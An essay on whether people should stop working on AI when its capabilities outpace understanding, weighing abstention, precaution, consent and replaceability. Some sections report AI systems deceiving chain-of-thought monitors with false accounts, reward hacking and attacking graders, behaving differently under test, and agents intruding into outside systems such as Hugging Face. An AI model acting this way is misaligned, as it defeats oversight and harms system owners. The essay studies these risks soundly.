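# Should people stop working on AI when its capabilities outpace our understanding of it?

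## The question and the argument for abstaining

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that its capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Whether someone who believes this has a duty to stop contributing is a question in applied ethics, though most people face it when making an ordinary decision about work. A software engineer might be offered a job training models at a frontier AI company, one of the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable systems. A designer might think of a product that would run on such a model, as Andy Matuschak did. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), he worried that capabilities were "growing much more quickly than our ability to understand or cope with them". Others already work at these companies, as Jacob Coxon did until he resigned from Anthropic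 in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives".

The stakes differ by case. An engineer who declines an offer leaves a vacancy that the company will try to fill. A designer who drops an idea may be the only person who would have pursued it, at least for a while. An employee who resigns gives up access and influence as well as a salary.

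Advice on the job offer differs sharply, even among people who agree about most of the facts. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours judges in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies speed up progress towards systems that could cause a catastrophe. It still answers "it's complicated", because it thinks some roles reduce the danger by more than they add to it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a similar view of the companies but answers no to every engineer who asks.

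### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or weight, stored as a number. Training sets these weights, so nobody enters them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than a hundred experts, describes two main stages of training.

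The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect and clean examples, many from the internet, and run the network on them. At this stage, a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a broad range of information but is a poor assistant.

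Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs and penalises others so that the rewarded kind becomes more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Much of the recent progress has come from training models at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

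Developers choose the data, the design of the network and the rewards, but not what the network computes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts this with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it picked one word over another. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. The gardener controls the water, the light and the trellis, but the plant's exact shape emerges by itself.

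Looking inside a model is of limited help in understanding it. A model contains billions of numbers, and most of its individual units respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic's researchers have found ways to separate some of these concepts. Amodei says they extracted more than 30 million from one mid-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more.

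Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), divides it in two. Goal alignment concerns whether the system tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment concerns whether it acts on decent principles when its instructions conflict or when a situation is unlike anything in its training. Value alignment is harder because developers can only reward and penalise behaviour in the situations they thought to include, and have to hope that what the system learns carries over to others. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of when it does. By his account, OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

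Rewards bring a further difficulty, because a model that earns high scores may have learned the aim its developers intended or only how to earn high scores. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe models that increasingly cheat and lie to raise their scores, and that sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Paul Christiano is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, so he is describing the limits of a method he helped design. Because of these limits, developers can test a model at length, like the results, and still not know whether it has the aim they intended.

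### The argument in steps

The argument for abstaining is older than these methods. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a version of it in Wired (2000). Joy worked on making software more reliable and believed that this made the world safer. If that belief ever reversed, Joy wrote, "I would be morally obligated to stop this work." Applied to present-day AI and spelled out in full, the reasoning runs as follows:

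1. The capabilities of AI systems are growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.
2. Advancing a technology in that condition exposes other people to serious risk.
3. A person should not add to a serious risk to others without adequate justification.
4. Capabilities work, meaning work intended to increase what AI systems can do, adds to this risk.
5. The person considering the work has no adequate justification for doing it.
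6. So the person should abstain from it.

People who state the argument informally tend to leave out premise 5, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone could accept that AI is dangerous and that their own job makes it more so, and still have a good enough reason to do the job. The argument does not depend on predicting disaster, though its critics sometimes suppose it does. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent can accept premise 2, because that is a serious risk when billions of people are exposed to it and nobody has asked them.

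Many people who find this persuasive limit the duty to those whose contribution is substantial. Premise 3 then forbids only adding *substantially* to a serious risk, and premise 4 has to be established separately for each person. A researcher who discovers a much better training method would probably have the duty, but a newly hired engineer on a large team might not.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours estimates how much one more person adds to the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so the adviser puts the increase at one part in 6,000. The adviser thinks a safety-minded person could learn enough from capabilities work to outweigh so small an addition, but says this reasoning does not extend to significant labs or funders. This gives a rough threshold, but it treats all researchers as equal and uses share of the workforce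 rather than amount of risk. A tiny share of an enormous risk may still be more than anyone should impose on others. 80,000 Hours are themselves wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse unethical acts.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against joining a frontier company in any research role, including safety research, on the grounds that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling". This objection doesn't depend on a threshold, such as capabilities outpacing understanding.

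### What a person would abstain from

Abstention means declining to contribute, whether by refusing or leaving a job or by not building or publishing something. How much it requires of a person depends on the kind of work.

Capabilities work is the argument's narrowest target and the one it fits best. It includes training larger models, improving their design and training algorithms, and finding better data. When 80,000 Hours revised their advice in August 2024, they reported a general view that scaling up did most to speed progress and that post-training mattered less. But by early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed a growing share of the gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Engineers who work on post-training methods such as reinforcement learning therefore have little reason now to think that their work contributes much less to progress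 than scaling does.

The boundary of capabilities work is also unclear. Capabilities work is work *meant* to increase what systems can do, but premise 4 is about effects, and plenty of work has that effect without being meant to. 80,000 Hours lists sales, fundraising, communications and human resources at frontier companies among the roles that mostly accelerate progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a technique for making models do what people want, and it also made them far easier to sell.

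Abstaining from all AI work is a much larger demand, and the six steps do not support it. A team that trains a small system to read medical scans does not widen the gap between what the most powerful models can do and what people understand about them. An outside group that tests models for dangerous behaviour usually does not widen it either. Anyone who thinks these people should stop too needs another reason, perhaps that the whole field makes the leading companies look more respectable.

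Even using AI contributes something to its development, because subscribers pay the company and developers study user feedback to improve their products. Without a qualification about substantial contributions, an argument about people who train frontier models would also condemn a student who asks a chatbot to check an essay. The qualification also lets an engineer consistently refuse to train models while using them every day.

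### A duty, a choice, or a rule for everyone

If abstaining from AI work is a duty, a person who takes such a job does wrong unless some excuse applies. People often confuse this claim with two weaker ones. The first is that abstaining is merely permissible, so nobody can fairly complain when an engineer turns the job down. The second is that abstaining is admirable but more than morality requires, like giving away half one's income. Someone can consistently praise a colleague who resigned on principle without blaming those who stayed.

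Duties also vary in strength. 80,000 Hours endorse a rule of thumb against work that mainly speeds up progress towards the most powerful systems, but add that it is not always decisive. Even the Forum post that always answers no calls its verdict on assisting such research "a very strong default".

Joy's version of the duty depends on what Joy believes, so on that reading it applies only to people who accept the premises. A colleague who has looked at the evidence and sincerely thinks the risk is small does nothing wrong by continuing. But people's surroundings influence their beliefs. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* observes that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects motivated reasoning and social conformity. If so, taking the job can lead someone to lose the belief that made the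 job wrong. A duty that depends on belief therefore has to include a duty to keep checking the belief, preferably with people whose income does not depend on the answer.

Abstaining differs from a ban or a pause because one person can do it without anyone's agreement and without binding anyone else. Joy's "relinquishment", a decision to limit dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge, was a collective project. Joy modeled it on the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and it would need verification. Such a policy also constrains people who reject the argument, so it needs a justification that applies to them too.

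A person can hold one of these positions without the other. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, but he continues to direct research at OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated AI researcher. That is consistent if he thinks that one company stopping alone would achieve little and that all of them stopping together would achieve a lot. Someone else might resign but oppose any law that forced others to stop.

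### Which premise each objection attacks

Few insiders deny premise 1, that AI's capabilities currently outpace our understanding of it. The dispute is over whether this gap will last. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models, but he feared that such models would arrive sooner.

A critic of premise 2, that advancing such a technology is dangerous, can point out that people often don't know how things work in detail, and that this is often harmless. For example, people understand economies and brain development only in outline. A critic can also argue that going slowly has its own dangers. If work on models stalls while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, a later advance could use all of that hardware at once, and people would have less time to study the intermediate systems.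 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, but considers it a complication rather than a refutation.

Few people reject premise 3, the rule against adding to serious risks without justification, but the argument depends on how strictly one reads it. Even driving to work adds to other people's risk of death. 80,000 Hours thinks it is too dogmatic to say that nobody may ever cause harm as part of a plan to do more good.

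The most familiar objection is to premise 4, that the work adds to the risk. If one engineer declines, another will do the same work, which economists and philosophers call replaceability. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is evidence that the company expects more from this candidate than from the next one, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest talent is scarce. It also says that common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would do it anyway. This last reply may well be right, but it doesn't defend premise 4, because it concedes that the person may add nothing to the risk and bases the duty to abstain on something else.

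The remaining objections accept the risk but dispute premise 5 by offering a justification. A person might work at an AI company to do safety research that is only possible there, to gain skills to use elsewhere later, or to help build defences against other people's AI. Pachocki regards defence as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it to excuse recklessness. Another common justification is that one's own employer is more careful than its rivals, so helping it lead makes everyone safer. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists this among the reasons in favour, but notes that it cannot be true of every lab at once.

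## When a gap between power and understanding is a reason to stop

### The evidence in late 2026

Some of the most alarming accounts of the gap come from people who work on the models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be sold safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought engineers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

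One of the few ways to check models is becoming less reliable. A monitor can read the steps a model writes out before it answers and catch a plan to break a rule. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have written a false account for the monitor to read. If so, the training that makes models more capable also weakens this check, and the gap between capability and understanding could widen even if safety researchers kept working at their present rate.

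These are anonymous accounts of models that outsiders cannot examine, and the most worried employees are probably the readiest to talk to a reporter. But senior staff have said similar things under their own names. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, two colleagues who stayed publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to get one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the same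 company, also thinks no developer has an adequate plan. Hubinger's remark about superintelligence concerns systems nobody has built, so it doesn't establish that today's models are out of control.

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that several existing AI models had attacked real computer systems during tests. In the worst case, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei accepts that the damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months of September, when he was writing.

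Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models entered outsiders' systems without permission. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet, so they did not have to break out of anything. The delay in finding out is perhaps more worrying than the intrusions. One of the four happened in January, and the company found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A much wider search, through roughly 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

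Ordinary carelessness explains much of this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental alarm, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and adds that software can do terrible damage without a will. This is enough to support premise 1 of the argument for abstaining, because a badly configured test is one way control fails.

The best outside estimate of the resulting danger comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far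 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models may be better at covert action than the company believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

On balance, this finding supports the argument for abstaining. If current models are safe mainly because they are weak, then making them more capable removes the main reason they are safe. An engineer can't cite today's low risk as a reason to carry on unless alignment and safeguards are improving fast enough to keep stronger models safe.

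AI capabilities are growing faster than before. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models were helping. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company seems to have made as much progress on standard tests in one year as in the previous two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that July's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for the speed-up, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that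 AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

No comparable figure exists for understanding. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Anyone who says the gap is widening is therefore comparing capabilities, which can be roughly measured, with understanding, which people can only judge. Many of those best placed to judge agree that it is widening, which makes premise 1 likely.

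### Why ignorance might forbid action

Even a wide gap between AI's capabilities and our understanding of it is a reason to stop only if we also accept a principle about when people shouldn't build what they don't understand. Norbert Wiener, Hans Jonas and Bill Joy each proposed one.

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science* in 1960. An engineer, Arthur Samuel, had written a program that learned to play draughts well enough to beat him, and Wiener took this as proof that a machine could go beyond what its maker foresaw. He thought people would be too slow to step in when a fast machine went wrong, though the usual view was that they always could. He compared them to a driver who sees the danger and brakes, but whose car may already have hit the wall. He concluded that a machine's makers have to be quite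 sure in advance that the purpose they give it is the one they want. As an example, he imagined a machine that had learned war from a game and won a real war on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

Wiener concluded from this that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they made, but thought that understanding might come far too late. His rule permits any amount of progress as long as understanding keeps up.

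Samuel answered in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces nothing that people have not put into it. His claim is harder to defend for systems whose behaviour emerges from training. Nobody at OpenAI put in a plan to attack Hugging Face. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and supporter of openly available models, points out in the newsletter Interconnects that the agents' misbehaviour unfolded over months and that OpenAI did not know about some of the hacks for weeks. Human supervision was too slow in the way Wiener described.

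The philosopher Jonas gave a more general argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects stayed close in time and place, so ordinary good sense could foresee them. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, which creates a duty to know what one's actions will cause. But people's knowledge of how to predict these effects lags behind their knowledge of how to produce them. Jonas concluded that people must treat their ignorance as a moral reason to restrain themselves.

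In practice this meant giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones when the stakes are high enough. Jonas argued that evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps and leaves little time to correct them. People choose the first step freely, but they soon have little choice about the steps that follow. Large gambles also put at risk things that belong to others. Some of this is unavoidable in ordinary life, but Jonas held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity. He made an exception for a leader who risks everything to prevent a supreme evil, but not for someone who does so to bring about an improvement, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

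The exception could apply to only some of the reasons AI developers give for continuing. On Jonas's view, someone who builds AI to cure disease is gambling for an improvement and may not do so if extinction is a real possibility. Someone who builds it because an authoritarian state would otherwise get there first is trying to prevent an evil. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives both reasons for continuing. The exception could allow only the second, and only if building AI prevents an evil comparable to the one it risks, which is hard to argue when the risk is that everyone dies.

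The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against possible disasters rules out everything, because every course of action, including doing nothing, might lead to one. Halting AI, for example, might leave the world without a vaccine in a future pandemic. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), limited the rule to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are both realistic and intolerable, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option already secures. AI meets the first condition if Cotra is right about the state of measurement. The other two are open to dispute. Lambert doubts that the very worst outcomes are realistic, and anyone with an incurable illness may care a great deal about the gains.

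Joy's 2000 essay gives a reason to think that misjudging some technologies is worse than misjudging others. He wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might be able to copy themselves. An engineered organism can spread from a single error, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Making such an organism might also take little more than knowledge, while a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities. Joy did not trust defences to keep up, so he proposed relinquishment.

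Joy also recalled that the physicists who built the atomic bomb feared the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. By Joy's account, they calculated the chance as three in a million and went ahead. Hubinger's estimate for AI is more than thirty thousand times as high. The comparison is a little unfair, because the physicists worked from established theory and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. But people worry about AI partly because there is no theory from which to calculate a better figure.

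Others have shared Joy's fear but doubted his remedy. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He thought the only safety available was relative and lay in day-to-day judgement. Nielsen, who worked on AI and came to wonder whether to work on science at all, adds that a perfectly obedient AI system would still be dangerous if it obeyed a cult that wanted to kill everyone. Someone with this worry would have a reason not to work on AI even after researchers' understanding had caught up with its capabilities.

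### Building first and understanding later

The historical objection to stopping is that useful technologies have often come before the theory that explains them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, but Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines only in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how they work. If engineers had waited for a theory of steam engines before building them, they might never have got one, because Carnot was trying to explain engines that already existed.

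So building something can't be wrong just because we lack a theory of it. But early engineers, who couldn't say what heat was, still had a good deal of control. They could stop an engine by shutting a valve, and it ran the same whether or not an inspector was watching. AI developers can't count on a model to behave the same when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

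Steam engines also failed in ways that left people able to learn and try again, which trial and error requires. Boilers often burst, and more than a thousand people died when those on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865. Engineers and legislators studied such disasters, and later boilers were safer.

Lambert and the Anthropic staff disagree about whether AI's failures will be of this kind. Lambert calls the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", though he thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks are worth debating. The typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Nolan, put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe much higher, at 5 per cent. Lambert thinks insiders overrate how far AI can speed up its own development, because people still have to make decisions and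 allocate resources, and because models that excel at mathematics remain weak in intuition and creativity. He may well be right about the human bottlenecks, but his point about creativity looked less convincing by November, when an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

Lambert accepts part of premise 1. He thinks that the companies watch their models too loosely and that financial pressure will stop them from staying cautious for long. He objects to people who are uncertain how AI works now and conclude that nobody can ever understand it, which he calls a form of giving up. That's a fair objection, but the argument for abstaining assumes only that dangerous capabilities may arrive before we understand AI. One reader replied to Lambert that the Hugging Face attack had already shown a serious loss of control without runaway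 self-improvement.

Lambert's argument is stronger on severity. The incidents of 2026 did modest damage and people recovered from them, as we would expect if AI were going to follow the pattern of the steam boiler. But if METR is right that weak capabilities have kept the danger low, we would also expect small accidents before a much larger one. We cannot tell from the record so far which reading is right.

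Another objection is that people can learn to make AI safe only by building it. An essay published by NDTV compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can study safety on the ground but can't really test it without going up. Amodei gives a similar reason for seeing little sense in a pause in 2023. He argues that the models of that time could not deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those faults by studying them. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

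This argument supports having built today's models, but it gives little reason to build much stronger ones quickly. If researchers have barely started studying the models they already have, a new one mostly adds to the backlog. Amodei himself concludes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The argument would be stronger if researchers ran out of things to learn from existing models. Even then, its defenders would have to explain what researchers could learn from the next model that was worth the added risk, because otherwise the same reasoning would justify building every later model, including a fatal one.

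### The cost of waiting, and who has agreed to the risk

Delay also harms people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a certain number of deaths each year, postponing it by a year means roughly that many more people die.

A rough calculation shows how large a reduction in risk would justify delaying AI by a year. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, but it would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts the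 total risk at 10 per cent, that is about a thirteenth of the risk. If AI would prevent only a tenth of all deaths, removing a hundredth of the risk would be enough. The required reduction is even smaller if we also count future generations.

These figures probably overstate the harm of waiting. Scientists could keep using existing models for medical research while companies trained stronger ones more slowly, so a year's delay in training would not set every cure back by a year. But if the risk of extinction is as low as Lambert thinks, delay would save too few lives in this calculation to be worth it, and the case for waiting would depend on preventing lesser disasters. Much of the disagreement about the harm of delay therefore comes from different estimates of the risk.

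Adding up lives also ignores whether anyone has the right to make the trade. A patient may choose a dangerous operation for the chance of a cure, but a surgeon may not perform it without the patient's consent, even when the odds are good. AI developers are more like the surgeon, because a few companies are making a choice whose consequences would fall on billions of people. The NDTV essay, which reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, argues that the choice should be made more democratically. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and lists time for public deliberation as one benefit of slowing down.

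Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict. Nobody obtained it for cars or aircraft, and a single objector could block anything. Stopping would also affect people with fatal illnesses, who haven't agreed to wait. A more workable standard is that people exposed to a risk should share in the benefits and have some means of limiting it, usually through law. Road traffic roughly meets this standard, since most people use roads and legislatures set the speed limits. Frontier AI may come to offer benefits just as wide, but the public has little means of limiting its risks. The companies decide in private what to train, and the public may hear of a dangerous incident only months later. Restricting sales would not solve this because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

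The lack of consent gives a reason to hold back even at a fairly low probability of disaster. The strength of that reason depends on what people stand to lose and whether they could recover. Companies often release flawed software without asking the public, and few people think this a grave wrong, because the companies can usually repair the harm or compensate for it. The lack of consent matters more when the risk is extinction, because nobody could repair that harm or compensate anyone for it.

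### Never, or not at this pace

The argument supports different kinds of stopping depending on whether waiting would narrow the gap. Suppose that a failure would be severe and irreversible and that the people exposed to it have had no say. If a few more years of research would probably give us an adequate understanding of the system, these facts favour a delay. If no amount of research would help, a delay only postpones the same risk, and the choice is between taking it and never building the system. In either case, a delay would achieve little if nobody used it for safety research.

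Few people hold that nobody should ever build advanced AI, however well they come to understand it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding, although its title may suggest a permanent prohibition. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary by recounting how agents broke loose within OpenAI and went on to hack other companies. The book's thesis assumes a very wide gap between AI's power and our understanding of it. A prohibition that remained after that gap had closed would need a different justification, such as Nielsen's worry about what malicious people could do with an obedient system.

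Most people who are alarmed about AI object to the speed of its development. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, the designer Matuschak (2023) describes his worry as "a pace issue". He hopes to see AI with general human-level abilities in his lifetime, but wants people to develop it more slowly or more carefully. In the lectures he presents with Wiblin, Paul Christiano says people should probably slow down now. He believes if they built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50%.

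Amodei also wants a slower pace. He calls stopping both infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs, without really arguing for it. The complaint has some force when the company's head of alignment science says that it has no plan for superintelligence. Anthropic may yet find one. Until then, its leaders can hope but not know that AI can be built safely, and Wiener's rule would require their understanding to catch up before they went further.

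An individual employee usually can't set the pace. A researcher who would gladly train the same models at half the speed can only accept or refuse the job at full speed, so may have as much reason to refuse it as someone who thinks nobody should ever build them. Unlike that person, a researcher who objects only to the pace should be willing to return once understanding catches up, and should be able to say roughly what would count as catching up. It might be a reliable test for concealed aims, or a judgement by outside evaluators that safeguards would keep even much stronger versions of the models safe.

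## What happens to the work when one person declines it

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks since the 1980s underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). In January 2026 he was still saying that AI "would have been developed without me" (The Indian Express, *‘They will wipe us out’*). By November, he thought people might have been better off without AI (Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*).

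Hinton called this an excuse, but it includes a testable claim about the counterfactual effect of his work. That effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him. For it to be zero, somebody else had to be ready to do the same work about as well and about as soon, and free to do it without dropping other AI research.

If Hinton had declined to work on AI, others could plausibly have reached the same results eventually, but it is doubtful that they would have done so as soon. CityNews' *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) summarises his Nobel lecture, in which he recalled that students in three laboratories, his own and those of Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, used Boltzmann machines to prepare neural networks for training between 2006 and 2011. So other able people were working on the same problem, but Hinton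 had created the Boltzmann machine, and two of his students had shown by 2009 that the technique beat the best existing methods of recognising fragments of speech. If his work brought modern AI forward by even a few years, it left that much less time for safety research, and he now says that superintelligence is coming faster than he expected.

Hinton has a second defence, which is easy to confuse with the first. In Stockholm in 2024 he said he felt no guilty regret, meaning regret over something he had known was wrong when he did it. This defence depends on what he knew when he did the research, not on who might have replaced him. It is a good defence for someone who started in the 1980s, but an engineer who accepts a job today believing that capabilities are outpacing understanding can use only the first.

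### Comparing a worker with the runner-up

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill stated the excuse more precisely. He imagines Sophie, a doctor who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she declined, the charity would hire one of its many other applicants, who would be slightly less efficient and save nine. Sophie therefore makes a difference of one life a week.

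MacAskill then applies the same subtraction to a harmful job. Sophie could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she refused, someone else would take the job and probably keep the money, and the company would emit just as much carbon dioxide. On these assumptions, nobody is worse off because Sophie took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks that even the people most at risk from climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

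An engineer with an offer from a frontier AI company could reason the same way. If the runner-up would train the same models, accepting the job adds nothing to the risk, and premise 4 of the argument for abstaining is false in this case. MacAskill asks only which career does more good, not what anyone is obliged to do. He deals separately with objections about harm and integrity that would apply even if his subtraction were right.

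MacAskill's two examples are not quite consistent. He assumes that a charity with good selection criteria will hire the better doctor, which is why Sophie saves ten lives and her replacement nine. But a petrochemical company presumably tries to hire the better engineer too, and he sees no reason to think Sophie would cause more emissions than her replacement. He suggests she might cause fewer, because she cares about the climate. That could be true of an engineer with some freedom over how a plant runs. It is harder to believe of someone whose job is to make models more capable, because doing that job well largely means adding to the risk. If the ten and the nine measured progress in capabilities instead of lives saved, Sophie would add one unit of progress every week by taking the job.

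### Where the replacement comes from

When someone declines a job, the runner-up who takes it usually has a job already. In his 2012 master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd called the comparison with a single replacement the "Simple Analysis" and argued that it stops too early. The replacement's move leaves another post vacant, someone else fills that one, and so on, which Todd called the Iteration Effect. His "Sophisticated Analysis" adds up the consequences of every step in the chain.

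An invented example shows how much the later steps can matter. Suppose we could score each engineer's yearly contribution to AI capabilities. Ana has an offer from a frontier company, where she would contribute 10. Bilal, the runner-up, would contribute 9 there and now contributes 8 at a rival AI company. If Bilal left, the rival would replace him with Chen, who works at a web-design firm and would contribute 7 at the rival.

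If Ana accepts, she contributes 10 and Bilal stays at the rival and contributes 8, for a total of 18. If she declines to work in AI at all, Bilal takes her place and contributes 9, and Chen takes Bilal's job and contributes 7, for a total of 16. The field loses 2 units, twice the difference between what Ana and Bilal would contribute in the same job. If the rival can't replace Bilal, the total drops to 9 and the field loses half its progress. But if Bilal had been working at a bank, the field would lose only 1 unit, because the vacancy he left would be outside AI.

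Whether a frontier company can replace an engineer who declines the work doesn't settle whether the field loses a worker. The company can nearly always find someone, often by hiring from another frontier company, which then has a vacancy of its own to fill. The field loses a worker only if an AI employer somewhere along this chain gives up on filling a post, which may happen at a company the engineer has never heard of.

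### What supply and demand imply

Nobody can follow such a chain through thousands of people and jobs, so economists use a shortcut, which 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies to career choice. When one worker withdraws from a field, pay rises very slightly, which attracts some people from outside and leads employers to do without some posts. How much employment falls depends on which response is stronger.

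Economists measure the strength of each response as an elasticity. Let e_s be the elasticity of labour supply, so that a 1 per cent rise in pay leads e_s per cent more people to offer to work in the field. Let e_d be the size of the elasticity of labour demand, so that the same rise leads employers to want e_d per cent fewer workers. Suppose the field employs L people when one of them leaves, and pay then rises by a small fraction, x. About e_s × x × L newcomers arrive and employers drop about e_d × x × L posts. Pay stops rising when these two together make up for the one missing worker:

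e_s × x × L + e_d × x × L = 1

This gives x = 1 / (L × (e_s + e_d)). The fall in employment is the number of posts that employers drop:

e_d × x × L = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

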